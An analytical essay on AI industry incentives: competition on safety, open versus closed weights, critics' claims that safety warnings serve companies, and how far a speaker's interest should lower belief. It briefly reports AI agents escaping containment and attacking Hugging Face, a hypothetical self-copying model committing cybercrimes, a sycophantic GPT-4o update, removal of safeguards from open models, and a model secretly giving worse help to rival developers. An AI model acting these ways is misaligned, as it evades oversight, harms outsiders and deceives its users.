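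Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat from California, would use the law to strengthen competition on safety. Under his bill, a federal centre would define the best safety practices and identify which developers' models meet them. Those developers would get relief from a "liability thicket" of conflicting state laws. That might well make companies compete harder on whatever the centre measures. But it would also weaken the pressure they face from state liability laws, so the centre's measurements would have to be good enough to justify the trade-off.

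### Harms the market may miss

Critics of the case for competition argue that none of the four kinds of pressure would apply to the worst harms. Trout distinguishes accidents that hurt a company's customers from accidents that hurt other people. Markets discipline companies much better for the first kind, since people avoid products that might hurt them. Trout's example of the second kind is a model that copies itself to other servers during testing and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. The model would have no customers yet who could leave in response. The July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's test agents was a much milder case of the same kind.

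Liability covers harm to outsiders in principle, but it becomes less effective once the damage exceeds what the company owns. Rare disasters are also hard to insure, because insurers have no past losses from which to calculate a premium, and one faulty model could cause thousands of claims at once. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* proposes that the US government prepare to cover catastrophic losses that private insurers can't absorb, as it does for nuclear accidents. Recruits and journalists can't compare companies' records on a disaster that hasn't happened.

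The objection goes slightly too far. Liability can deal with moderate harm to outsiders, some engineers will refuse to work for a company they consider reckless even if it has never had an accident, and a company's owners don't want to be ruined. But even together, the four kinds of pressure are weak against harm that is very rare and larger than a company could ever pay for. Askell and colleagues add that fast progress makes this problem worse. If one new model could put a company years ahead of its rivals, it could gain that lead before customers or courts had time to respond.

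The claim that competition *helps* is therefore strong for frequent harms that customers can recognise. Amodei makes a version of this claim when he calls the race to the top a way to counteract the race to the bottom, which he says is "very real". The claim that competition *always* makes AI safe, or is the best way to do so, is much harder to support, because it requires customers to understand the risks, companies to be able to pay for all the harm they cause, and the market to respond before the harm becomes irreversible. People who say that liability makes regulation unnecessary rely on something close to this stronger claim. Evidence from other industries can show how often its conditions hold.

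### What "open" can mean

The argument for openness has a similar problem, because people use "openness" to mean several different things. A company can publish the code it used to train or run a model, or the weights (the trained parameters), which let anyone with suitable computers run the model. It can also publish its research without releasing a model, or tell the public when something has gone wrong.

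| What a company shares | What outsiders can do | What they still can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Read and correct the program line by line | Know what a model trained with it has learned |
| Weights | Run, test and modify the model | See what data and methods shaped it |
| Research | Use or repeat a method, such as a test for deception | Examine the company's private models |
| Reports of incidents | Learn what went wrong and guard against it | Check that the account is complete |

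Most "open" AI models are open only in their weights. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) lists sixteen notable releases, none of which includes the information about training data that the usual definition of open source requires. A public consortium in Switzerland has gone further, releasing a model with its weights, data and training code. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that also sharing data, code and documentation helps researchers understand a model better.

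Companies can also disclose incidents while keeping their weights private. LawAI (2026), a research institute on AI and the law, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all announced serious failures to contain AI agents by late August 2026. OpenAI's and Anthropic's best models are closed. The public benefited from learning about these failures, but that doesn't mean it would have benefited from being able to download the agents.

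### The case for open weights

Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, made the best-known case for open weights in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, a letter that accompanied Meta's Llama 3.1 models in July 2024. He wrote that open-source AI "will be safer than the alternatives". Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (July 2026) made a more recent version of the case, urging the US government not to restrict open models too soon. By early August, Microsoft counted more than 270 companies and organisations among the letter's signatories.

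Both letters appeal to the history of software. When programmers can read a program's code, someone is likely to notice a mistake and correct it, and open-source software now runs most of the internet. Zuckerberg argued that open models should likewise be safer because many people can examine them. The 2026 letter adds that a closed model can fail in ways that outsiders can't detect.

The "many inspectors" argument fits code better than weights. A programmer can often find a bug in a readable line of code and fix it there, but a model's weights are billions of numbers that nobody can read that way. Outsiders can still test how the model behaves and train it to behave differently, and more testers will probably find more faults. But finding a fault in a model is easier than fixing it, so the argument better supports the claim that open weights help people find problems than the claim that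 they help people fix them.

Open weights also give defenders the same tools as attackers. The signatories argue that if criminals use advanced AI to break into computers, the people protecting those computers need models about as capable. Zuckerberg made the related argument that if everyone has similar models, governments and large institutions should be able to hold off small groups of criminals, because they can run those models on far more computers.

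This argument depends on whether defence is roughly as easy as attack. Amodei doubts that it will be in biology. In a reply that Anthropic published three days after the letter, he wrote that a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while developing and distributing a defence would take years even if all went well. He agreed with the signatories that open weights widen access and strengthen competition, and he opposed a ban. But he did not accept that open weights *necessarily* make safeguards easier to develop or help defenders more than attackers. He wanted developers to test all sufficiently capable models before release, whether open or closed. Computer security may well differ from biology, and the record of past releases is better evidence than an analogy with either field.

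The strongest safety argument for open weights is probably that they allow independent research. People who use a company's model over the internet normally see only its answers, and the company can change the model or cut off their access. Researchers who have the weights can study what happens inside the model, retrain it, and let others repeat their experiments on the same version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) gives the example of R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose release let outside researchers do safety work on a model close to the frontier. A company could offer some of this access privately to researchers it trusts, but then it would decide who could study the model's faults.

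The remaining argument is that if only a few companies control the best models, they also have the power to decide who may use them and for what. A failure or a theft at one of them could affect everyone who depends on it. *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (Gladstein, 2026) adds a privacy argument from work with the Human Rights Foundation. A dissident who plans a protest with a commercial chatbot sends those plans to a company, and a government may demand them or a spy may steal them. If the dissident runs an open model on a private computer, nobody else needs to see the plans.

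Gladstein calls open weights "the only way" for dissidents to get this protection. That seems nearly right for privacy from the AI company, since a published research paper would be no use to dissidents. But the argument supports releasing models that are good enough for their work, not a company's most capable model, unless they need abilities that only that model has. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recognises that some models might enable severe misuse if developers released the weights, while others might concentrate a great deal of power if developers kept them closed.

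### No way to take it back

*Beyond the Binary* (2026) says that models with openly released weights have "no undo button". In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, within days, after users found that it flattered them and agreed with almost anything. OpenAI could do this because it controlled the computers that ran the model. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b. It released that model's weights in August 2025, and people now download them more than 3 million times a month.

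A developer can publish a safer version of an open-weight model, but anyone can keep the old one. A flaw in a web server mostly endangers the people who run it, so they want the correction. But if a model will help someone make a weapon, the danger is to other people, and the person running it may prefer the uncorrected version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports that people have already retrained thousands of open-weight text models to remove their safeguards. The developer also can't watch how people use copies on their own computers, so it may never learn how much harm a release has done.

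Defenders of openness reply that closed models aren't fully under control either, because thieves could steal the weights. Zuckerberg thought that America's adversaries would probably succeed. A stolen model is as hard to recall as a published one. But theft is uncertain, and a thief may keep the model secret, whereas a release gives the weights to everyone. The risk of theft is therefore a better reason to secure closed models than to publish them.

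The signatories of the 2026 letter accept that a developer loses control of weights once it releases them. Their main claim about safety, that openness "may be one of the most important paths to AI safety and security", is also cautious. They claim that openness helps, so Amodei's objection to the word "necessarily" addresses a stronger claim than theirs. But they also want the government to avoid early restrictions, and to justify that, the benefits of open weights must outweigh the harm for the models that a restriction would cover.

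The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that the benefits of open weights may outweigh the added risk for models "not capable enough to be dangerous". The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) cites the report for this judgement but leaves out the condition, then discusses frontier models, which are the least likely to meet it.

Zuckerberg's letter made the stronger claim that open models would be safer than closed ones, and called open-source AI the world's "best shot" at both economic opportunity and security. He was also frank about Meta's interest. Meta did not make its money by selling access to models, and he did not want it to depend on a rival's closed technology, as it had depended on Apple's phones. The interests behind the 2026 letter are also clear. The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* points out that Nvidia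 sells chips to everyone and that several other signatories build open models, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would gain from restrictions on Chinese ones. But interest doesn't predict everything. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, notes that OpenAI later signed the letter.

By July 2025 Zuckerberg had become more cautious, and was citing the risks of superintelligence as a reason for Meta to be selective, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to open-source'*. A company that chooses which models to release no longer holds that release is always safer, and it needs a way to tell which ones are safe to publish.

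## The charge that warnings of danger are convenient too

Companies that build AI also warn about it, and critics find the warnings just as convenient as the reassurances. In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI were using essays, posts and speeches to the United Nations to say that their best models were dangerous and needed regulation. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, asked what they had to gain.

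Some critics answer that the warnings are good publicity. Others say the warnings distract people from the harm AI already does, or help the largest companies win rules that shut out rivals (regulatory capture). These charges need different evidence, and they don't fit together very well. A company that only wanted publicity would have no reason to ask for a law that lets the government block its products.

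### Publicity, distraction and capture

The publicity charge is that warnings of danger advertise the product, since a model powerful enough to threaten humanity must also be worth buying. The New Republic pointed out that Amodei published his plan for regulating AI in June 2026, soon after news that Anthropic was nearing a valuation of $1 trillion. The timing proves little, since almost anything published by a company growing that fast will follow some good financial news. *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* (Thompson, 2026) gives a better example. In April Anthropic announced a model called Mythos Preview and said it was too dangerous to release, largely because of its skill at finding and exploiting security flaws. Two months later the company released Fable, a version with safeguards. Ben Thompson, who writes about the technology business, sympathises with people who call this scaremongering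 for marketing. But he also found Fable extremely impressive, and could believe that the earlier caution was justified. A warning can be true even if it also advertises the model, and outsiders can check whether the model is as capable as the warning implies.

Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that talk of existential risk distracts from present dangers, such as military AI that already helps to kill people. Aidan Gomez is chief executive of Cohere, a smaller company that competes with OpenAI and Anthropic for business customers. He told the *Guardian* in October 2023 that long-term risks deserved study but could divert politicians from immediate problems such as misinformation.

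This charge fits Amodei's own writing only in part. His June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, gives more space to lost jobs, surveillance, autonomous weapons and other policy questions than to catastrophe. Shoker also counts hacking by AI agents among the subjects the companies would rather avoid, yet the July attack on Hugging Face was one of Amodei's two main reasons for wanting a slowdown. She has a better case on data centres. Amodei says AI companies should absorb any rise in electricity prices, but he also treats public hostility to data centres as largely an outlet for wider economic anxieties, which is a convenient view for a company that needs more data centres.

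The capture charge is about specific rules. Amodei wants independent testers to examine every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. They would look for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the others worse. The government could block a model that failed. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares this kind of arrangement to letting brand-name drug makers design an approval process too expensive for any generic drug to pass.

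The comparison is imperfect, because the threshold would spare small developers and the tests would apply to Anthropic's own models. But the plan would probably be harder on companies that publish their weights. Amodei says the government should be able to have a dangerous release "blocked or reversed", and nobody can reverse the release of open weights. A cautious regulator would therefore have to be stricter with an open model than with an equally capable closed one. That would help Anthropic, but it might also be the right policy, because open releases are irreversible.

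### Bootleggers and Baptists

Economists call this situation "bootleggers and Baptists", after a 1983 article by Bruce Yandle. Yandle began reviewing proposed regulations for the US government in 1976, and found that some businesses were afraid he would succeed in getting rid of costly rules he had expected them to hate. *Bootleggers and Baptists* explains this with the laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because the laws closed their competitors for a day.

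In Yandle's account, the Baptists give politicians a respectable public reason for the rule, and the bootleggers give them money. The Baptists will also watch for violations, so the bootleggers don't have to. Yandle adds in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999) that the two groups care about different parts of a law. Baptists might support a ban on *drinking* on Sundays, but bootleggers never would. The bootleggers' influence therefore tends to show in the details, such as clauses that exempt existing businesses, set stricter limits for new ones or require a particular technology.

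Yandle's favourite example from the 1970s is a 1977 American law that required every new coal-fired power plant to install scrubbers, expensive equipment that removes sulphur from smoke, even if the plant burned low-sulphur coal. Most environmental groups celebrated. So did producers of high-sulphur coal in the eastern states, because their western competitors had lost the advantage of selling cleaner coal.

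A rule with bootleggers behind it isn't necessarily a bad rule. In the early 1990s, rules to protect the northern spotted owl closed more than five million acres of federal forest to logging, and lumber prices soared. The timber company Weyerhaeuser had to restrict logging on 320,000 acres of its own land, but higher prices more than made up for it, and its profit in the first quarter of 1992 was 81% higher than a year before. Its gains are not evidence of whether the owls needed the forest. Yandle offers his theory as a way of predicting which rules will pass and last, and he thinks such coalitions are "everywhere". *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), a working paper by another economist with long experience in government, also calls the pattern universal. If good and bad rules alike have bootleggers behind them, finding one is little more than a reason to read the details of a rule.

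Amodei's list does fairly well on Yandle's clues. It does not exempt established companies, and it requires a result (passing a test) rather than a particular technology. A critic should look next at who sets the threshold, who writes the tests and who pays the testers.

### When belief suits the business

Two of the best critics accept that Anthropic's leaders mean what they say. Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics at George Washington University, wrote *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in* (2026) in September, after Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, publicly resigned and warned of disaster. Karpf says the people who give such warnings believe them, and he treats the marketing hype as a by-product. But he denies that their belief gives anyone else a reason to share it. He says that nearly everyone in AI safety belongs to the Rationalists, a community that formed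 online around improving its members' reasoning, and that they have talked one another into the same extreme conclusions.

A week later, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) turned to Amodei's plan for pacing AI development. He grants that Amodei's concern is genuine but calls the plan "a series of proposals that all benefit Anthropic". He is especially doubtful about placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. Amodei had compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, and Karpf replies that banks admit supervisors because the government requires it. He also asks who would pay the evaluators, since Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He argues that if evaluators earn a fifth of that for the same work, they will eventually apply to join the company, and if they earn the same, the money will probably come from people invested in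 it. Karpf thinks the arrangement would resemble the one between Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, and its auditor Arthur Andersen.

Karpf goes too far when he says that Amodei wants the public to trust the industry to regulate itself. Amodei had already asked in June for compulsory tests and a government veto. But Karpf's question about pay still needs an answer. METR's experience at Anthropic also supports his worry about voluntary access, since the company was able to end part of METR's study early.

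Karpf and the *Washington Examiner* also make nearly opposite complaints. The *Examiner* fears rules so strict that rivals can't meet them, while Karpf fears rules so soft that Anthropic doesn't have to change. Either kind of rule would benefit Anthropic, but fixing one problem would make the other worse.

Thompson is more interested in what sincere belief allows a company to do. He argues that frontier models are expensive to build and that cheaper open models soon copy them, so a company like Anthropic needs to stay close to its users and learn from their data. When Anthropic released Fable, it announced that it would keep all user data for 30 days, which it said was necessary to stop people from getting around the safeguards. It also said that, to avoid speeding up less careful developers, Fable would secretly give worse help to anyone using it to develop frontier language models. Anthropic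 estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. After objections, it made the restriction visible, and Fable now hands such requests to a weaker model and tells the user.

Anthropic had a safety argument for each policy, and each policy also suited its business. Thompson says the arguments work because "to Anthropic, they aren't justifications." In his account, Anthropic's staff think they are unusually worried about superintelligence and therefore unusually fit to control it, and this belief excuses one decision after another. He compares the company to Apple, which has always presented self-serving choices as good for its users, "and often they were".

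Thompson overreaches when he concludes that Anthropic's leaders effectively want power over everything and everyone. A company can refuse to help its competitors without wanting that kind of power. But his account explains the company's conduct better than a plot does, because it requires no dishonesty. If people at the company sincerely believe the safety argument for each decision, they can fail to notice that the arguments keep supporting what benefits the company.

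### Alexander's reply

Alexander (2026) calls all three charges "clearly false" in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*. He argues that experts outside the companies are just as worried, that the companies' leaders were worried before they had companies, and that the supposed plots would be very stupid.

Alexander cites several outside experts, starting with a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, mostly academics, who had presented papers at large AI conferences. More than half put the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe loss of control at 10% or more, and 72% wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority. He also cites Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning. The third, Yann LeCun, isn't worried, but Alexander notes that LeCun runs a $3 billion AI company. Alexander also lists people who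 made sacrifices when they left AI companies. Daniel Kokotajlo quit OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, though refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares.

The survey doesn't compare insiders with outsiders, so it can't show that they are *equally* worried, and Hinton was himself an insider at Google until 2023. But the survey shows that fear of AI is common among people with no company to promote. Karpf can explain the former employees' views by saying that they came from one small community, but that is a poor explanation for the views of more than half of a large group of conference researchers.

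This is good evidence that companies did not invent the fear, but much weaker evidence against regulatory capture, because Yandle's bootleggers need sincere Baptists. A company that hoped to profit from safety rules would benefit greatly from hundreds of independent scientists demanding them.

The evidence about the leaders' past is also strong. In October 2013, when Amodei had no job in technology, he took part in a debate about the dangers of superintelligence whose transcript runs to 62 pages. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he said on a podcast that he hoped organisations building AI could learn to cooperate. That year he hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, who proposed a coalition of AI developers that would eventually work with an international body similar to NATO. According to Hedley, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, couldn't see how this would help the company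 beat its competitors. Altman, whose sincerity Karpf doubts, wrote in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. OpenAI was founded months later.

People can't have adopted these views to sell products they did not yet have. Alexander's evidence even applies to part of the remedy, since Amodei wanted AI developers to cooperate long before he ran one, and a colleague complained that the idea did nothing for the business. But it doesn't apply to the rest, because in 2013 Amodei had no reason to consider whether his own company should build the most powerful models, keep its users' data or restrict what rivals could do with its products. He made those choices later, when he stood to gain a great deal from some of them.

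Events in June give some support to Alexander's argument that a plot would be stupid. The US government cited national security and ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, apparently because someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards. To comply, the company had to switch both models off for every customer for nearly three weeks. A company that keeps telling governments its products are dangerous risks having those products restricted. But Anthropic disputed the order, and Thompson asks why it would fight a government for "doing exactly what you claim to want". Amodei could answer that he wants a power limited to four specific risks, with protection against arbitrary decisions. That distinction is fair, but the limited power would also be easier for Anthropic to live with.

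The argument also works only against the claim that the warnings are a deliberate plan. Karpf describes hype as a by-product, and Thompson describes a company that believes its own explanations, so neither account requires anyone to have calculated that warnings would benefit the company.

In a dispute that began soon afterwards, people with the same fear differed widely over what to do about it. Some safety advocates want employees of reckless AI companies to resign at once and tell the public why, a strategy known as SURA ("stop unilaterally, raise awareness"). Alexander supports a global pause, but he opposes relying on SURA and wants to keep a fallback he calls plan C. Under that plan, the more careful companies would build very powerful AI as far ahead of the others as they could, then use the lead to make it safer before releasing it.

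Vitalik Buterin (2026), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects in *Contra Scott on SURA* that this is functionally the same as the plan of people who openly want to dominate the technology. He summarises both plans as saying that AI is dangerous and that their proponents are the good guys, so they should build it faster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, is as frightened of AI as Alexander is, but concludes that people who are building something that might kill everyone should stop unless they have a very good reason to continue. People with the same fear can therefore favour building or stopping, but only building lets a careful company keep its business. That company has to defend plan C with evidence about how large its lead is and how it will use that lead, since evidence that its founders were worried in 2013 is not enough.

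### Convenient claims by everyone else

Advocates of regulation also make convenient claims, such as that safety rules cost almost nothing and may even help a country compete. Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* attributes a cautious version of this claim to Alexander, who argued that safety rules would add at most 1–2% to the cost of training a model and might make the United States more competitive. The 1–2% figure is plausible, but it leaves out delay. If a new model stays ahead of its rivals for six months, a one-month wait for test results uses up a sixth of that lead, which could easily matter more than a 2% increase in training costs. Amodei has an interest in playing down the burden of the rules he proposes, but he is more candid than many advocates and says that regulation can reduce a product's benefits and discourage innovation.

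The AI Now Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of the industry, makes a more careful argument. It says that promoting national monopolies has not necessarily made countries competitive, and has not led smoothly to jobs or innovation. That is a reasonable answer to companies that equate their own success with the nation's, but it doesn't show that restraining large companies would produce innovation.

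Another convenient claim is that one policy will deal with both present and future harms. Karpf wants to slow the industry by opposing new data centres, because he expects a rushed industry to make products and services worse and because the government needs time to rebuild its ability to regulate. He doesn't believe that superintelligence will kill anyone, yet he invites readers to treat the insiders' warnings as "another argument for halting the data center buildout". Having fewer data centres would probably help with both kinds of harm, since AI companies need computing power both to sell today's products and to develop stronger models. It would do less about models that already run in existing data centres, and a company short of chips might cut its customers' share before it cut its research. Karpf makes a stronger claim than that the policy helps with both. He says that any *realistic*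 strategy for limiting AI's harms has to include slowing the industry through fights over data centres.

Opponents of regulation also reach convenient conclusions, in the opposite direction. Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) blames fear of superintelligence for decisions that make AI less transparent and concentrate it in fewer hands. The magazine's motto is "Free Minds and Free Markets", so its readers will welcome the conclusion that a movement for more control also fails to make AI safer. The article could be right that these decisions make AI less transparent, but a rule that forces companies to report accidents would make it more transparent, so the claim can't be true of all safety rules.

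The people who accuse others of having an interest often have one too. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, says that industry insiders and political groups are promoting many of the attacks on people who warn about AI, although he grants that the warnings also have well-funded backers. Butterick (2026), in *Big AI to humanity*, dismisses stories of rogue AI as a "vessel for fear" that does nothing for realistic policy. He discloses that he represents the plaintiffs in eight copyright cases over AI, so he presumably wants the public to focus on present harms. Lawfare recommends considering Amodei's views with "a degree of healthy skepticism" because of his stake in Anthropic. Butterick's readers could apply the same advice to him, though it doesn't specify how much skepticism is appropriate.

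## How much a speaker's interest should lower belief

Readers who want to apply healthy skepticism to Amodei or Butterick need to decide how much to apply. One possible answer is none, because rejecting a claim based on where it came from is what philosophers call the genetic fallacy. Who profits from an argument doesn't affect whether it is sound, and a critic should be able to point to the mistake in an unsound one. Roig-Loscertales (2026) takes a similar view of medicine in *Is there a funding bias in biomedical research?*, arguing that researchers should abandon the notion of funding bias because they can't simply assume that a company's studies give different results from anyone else's.

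Lewis agrees that a biased person may be right, but he thinks facts about the speaker still matter because listeners seldom see all the evidence. For example, a Christian apologist might explain to someone unsure whether God exists why the balance of reason favours belief. Everything she says may be true, but she has probably chosen and arranged it to favour her side, so the listener should discount her case somewhat even if he finds it persuasive.

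The genetic fallacy, judging a claim by its source, is a mistake when readers can see the whole argument, as with a mathematical proof. It is much less of a mistake when a company announces that its model is safe, because the announcement depends on tests that the company designed, ran and selected.

### What a statement is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs, gives the size of the discount:

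posterior odds = prior odds × P(says it | true) / P(says it | false)

The prior odds are the odds you gave the claim before the speaker said anything, and the posterior odds are the odds you should give it afterwards. The fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability that the speaker would make the statement if the claim were true, divided by the probability that they would make it if the claim were false.

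Suppose a company would call its product safe with probability 0.95 if it were safe and 0.80 if it weren't. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.80, or about 1.19, so a listener who starts at even odds should raise their belief that the product is safe to only 54%. The statement is very weak evidence, even though the company usually says the product is safe when it is. Silence would be stronger evidence. The company stays silent with probability 0.05 if the product is safe and 0.20 if it isn't, so silence should lower the listener's belief from 50% to 20%.

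Suppose a company admits that its product has a dangerous flaw. Few companies invent faults in their own products, so suppose it would do this with probability 0.30 if the flaw existed and only 0.03 if it didn't. The likelihood ratio is 10, and the listener's belief in the flaw rises from 50% to 91%. This is why courts and historians take admissions against interest seriously. An admission is weaker evidence when it also benefits the speaker. Critics say that warnings of danger also advertise AI models. If they are right, a company might issue a warning with probability 0.15 when there was no danger, and the same warning would raise belief only to 67%.

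A speaker's interest normally makes a statement weaker evidence, but not evidence for the opposite. If a company would call its product safe whether or not it was, the likelihood ratio is 1, and a listener who started at 50% should stay there. A listener who concludes from the reassurance that the product must be dangerous has overcorrected. Reassurance is evidence of danger only if the company is more likely to offer it when the product is unsafe. If the company would offer it with probability 0.60 when the product was safe and 0.90 when it wasn't, hearing it should lower the listener's belief that the product is safe from 50% to 40%.

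When speakers share an interest, repeating a claim adds less evidence than it seems to. Ten independent statements, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.19, would together raise belief from 50% to about 85%. But ten companies with the same reason to make a claim are not independent. If either all of them would make it or none would, their ten statements provide no more evidence than one.

The same formula shows why selected evidence can mislead even when every item is accurate. Suppose a safe model passes any given test 90% of the time and an unsafe one passes 50% of the time, independently of the other tests. If a company runs five tests and its model passes them all, a listener who began at even odds should be 95% sure it is safe. But if the company ran 20 tests and published only five passes, the listener would learn almost nothing from an identical report, because even an unsafe model would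 pass at least five of the 20 more than 99% of the time. LessWrong's *Filtered Evidence*, a page on a forum popular with Rationalists, says such evidence may be "highly misleading" but can still be useful to a careful reader. To use it, the reader has to know how the company chose what to publish.

### How honest people reach convenient conclusions

A company could call an unsafe product safe 80% of the time without lying, if its staff stop looking for problems once the results look good.

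Peter Ditto and David Lopez showed in 1992 how this can happen. Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions* quotes the psychologist Dan Gilbert's description of two of their experiments. In one, they told people they were being tested for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Each person put saliva on a strip of paper and waited to see whether it turned green. The researchers told some people that green meant they had the deficiency, and others that it meant they didn't. The strip was ordinary paper that never changed colour, and people who were hoping for green waited much longer before they accepted the result. In the other experiment, people judged a student's intelligence from unflattering information that they read one card at a time. Those who liked the student kept turning over cards in search of something better, while those who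 disliked the student soon stopped.

In *Motivated Reasoning and Performance on the Wason Selection Task*, Dawson, Gilovich and Regan describe people as asking "Can I believe this?" about a conclusion they like and "Must I believe this?" about one they dislike. Because people can find some evidence for almost any claim and a flaw in almost any evidence, the question they ask can determine what they conclude.

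Their own experiment used 44 Cornell students. A questionnaire classed each student as high or low in "emotional lability", roughly how strong and changeable their emotions were. Some students then had to test the hypothesis that, in a group of monks and rabbis, everyone with high lability had died early. The others tested the same hypothesis about low lability. Each of four cards represented one man, with his lability on one side and an early or late death on the other. The students could see only one side of each card and had to choose two to turn over. The correct choice includes the card showing a late death, because that man would disprove the hypothesis if he had the trait in question, but people usually overlook it. Among students whose own trait supposedly led to an early death, 11 of 24 chose correctly, compared with 2 of 20 among the others.

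The sample was small, but it suggests that a motive can improve reasoning as well as distort it. A company's critics are likely to find flaws in its reassurances that its own staff would miss, and the staff may be just as good at finding flaws in the critics' work. Discounting for bias can itself be biased, since people are tempted to ask who paid for a study only when they dislike its conclusion. Lewis warns that people who discount others too eagerly risk entrenching their own beliefs.

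Kunda (1990) argued that people can reach a conclusion they want only if they can find justifications that seem reasonable. The bias in a single judgement may also be slight. In *Evidence accumulation is biased by motivation* (2019), 84 people watched samples of products and judged whether they were visiting a television factory or a telephone factory, one of which was more desirable for them. They settled on the desirable factory after fewer samples, but they chose it only 53.7% of the time, slightly more often than it was the right answer. But a decision to release an AI model depends on many such judgements, and if all of them are slightly biased in the same direction, the final decision could be heavily biased.

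### Convergence without money

People can also come to believe that one option is best on two counts when they have nothing to gain from believing it. In *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) observe that risks and benefits probably rise together across the activities a society allows, because it tends to ban anything that is dangerous and useless. But people usually judge riskier activities to be less beneficial. For example, they see vaccines and antibiotics as very beneficial and not very risky, and cigarettes as risky with little benefit. Finucane and colleagues propose that people derive both judgements from a general feeling about the activity, a shortcut they call the affect heuristic.

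Researchers asked 54 psychology students in Western Australia to rate the risks and benefits of 23 items, such as cars, pesticides and nuclear power. About half could take as long as they liked, and the rest had 5.2 seconds per rating, which left little time for analysis. For each item, the researchers measured whether students who saw more benefit also saw less risk. The average correlation between risk and benefit ratings was −0.12 without time pressure and −0.37 with it. For alcoholic drinks, it went from 0.07 to −0.71. The difference was less clear when the researchers calculated the correlation across items for each student. Leaving out two extreme items, the average went only from −0.33 without time pressure to −0.45 with it.

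Their second experiment is more relevant to AI. They gave people information designed to change how they felt about a technology such as nuclear power. Reading that the technology was more beneficial led people to think it less risky, and reading that it was riskier led them to think it less beneficial. *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* reports two larger studies that replicated this finding.

Expecting AI to cure diseases may lead someone to feel that it is also fairly safe, and disliking AI may lead someone to conclude that it is both dangerous and useless. Neither person needs a financial interest to think this way, so a listener who discounts only paid speakers will probably trust enthusiastic volunteers and hostile academics too much.

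### How far sponsors shift published conclusions

Money still matters. Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero of the University of California collected 106 reviews of the health effects of passive smoking, published from 1980 to 1995. According to BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions* (1998), authors with ties to tobacco companies judged passive smoking harmless in 94% of their reviews, while other authors did so in 13% of theirs. When Barnes and Bero controlled for the other factors they examined, only these ties predicted a review's conclusion. Three quarters of the reviews did not disclose who had funded them.

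The report also says that industry-linked authors were 88 times more likely to reach this conclusion. The 88 must be an odds ratio, since 94% is only about seven times 13%.

Passive smoking does cause disease, so these percentages show how often each group called it harmless when it wasn't, which is the denominator of the likelihood ratio. Even if industry-linked authors would always call passive smoking harmless if it were, the ratio for their reviews could be at most 1 / 0.94, or about 1.06. A review of theirs that called it harmless should therefore have raised a reader's belief in that claim from 50% to at most 52%. For a review by an author without such links, the limit is about 88%.

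The figures don't prove that money changed anyone's mind, because tobacco companies could have hired people who already doubted the danger. A reader should lower their belief by the same amount either way. Besides picking agreeable reviewers, the industry also tried to produce research of its own. In 1981 the Japanese researcher Takeshi Hirayama reported that the non-smoking wives of heavy smokers had up to twice the usual risk of lung cancer. Hong and Bero, in *How the tobacco industry responded to an influential study*, document the industry's attempts to refute this with a "credible alternative study."

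Tobacco is an extreme case. The best general estimate comes from *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a review updated in 2017 by Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence. It combined 75 papers comparing company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). Cochrane rated the evidence on conclusions as low-quality. Sponsored studies' conclusions also matched their results less often, so a reader would do better to start with the results.

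Cochrane found no sign that sponsored studies were worse on the usual checks of method, and their blinding (keeping people unaware of who got which treatment) was more often satisfactory. The bias must therefore come from something those checks don't measure. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists sources suggested by the review authors, including how a sponsor frames the question, analyses the data and words the conclusion. A company could, for example, run a sound trial that compares its drug with a weak competitor.

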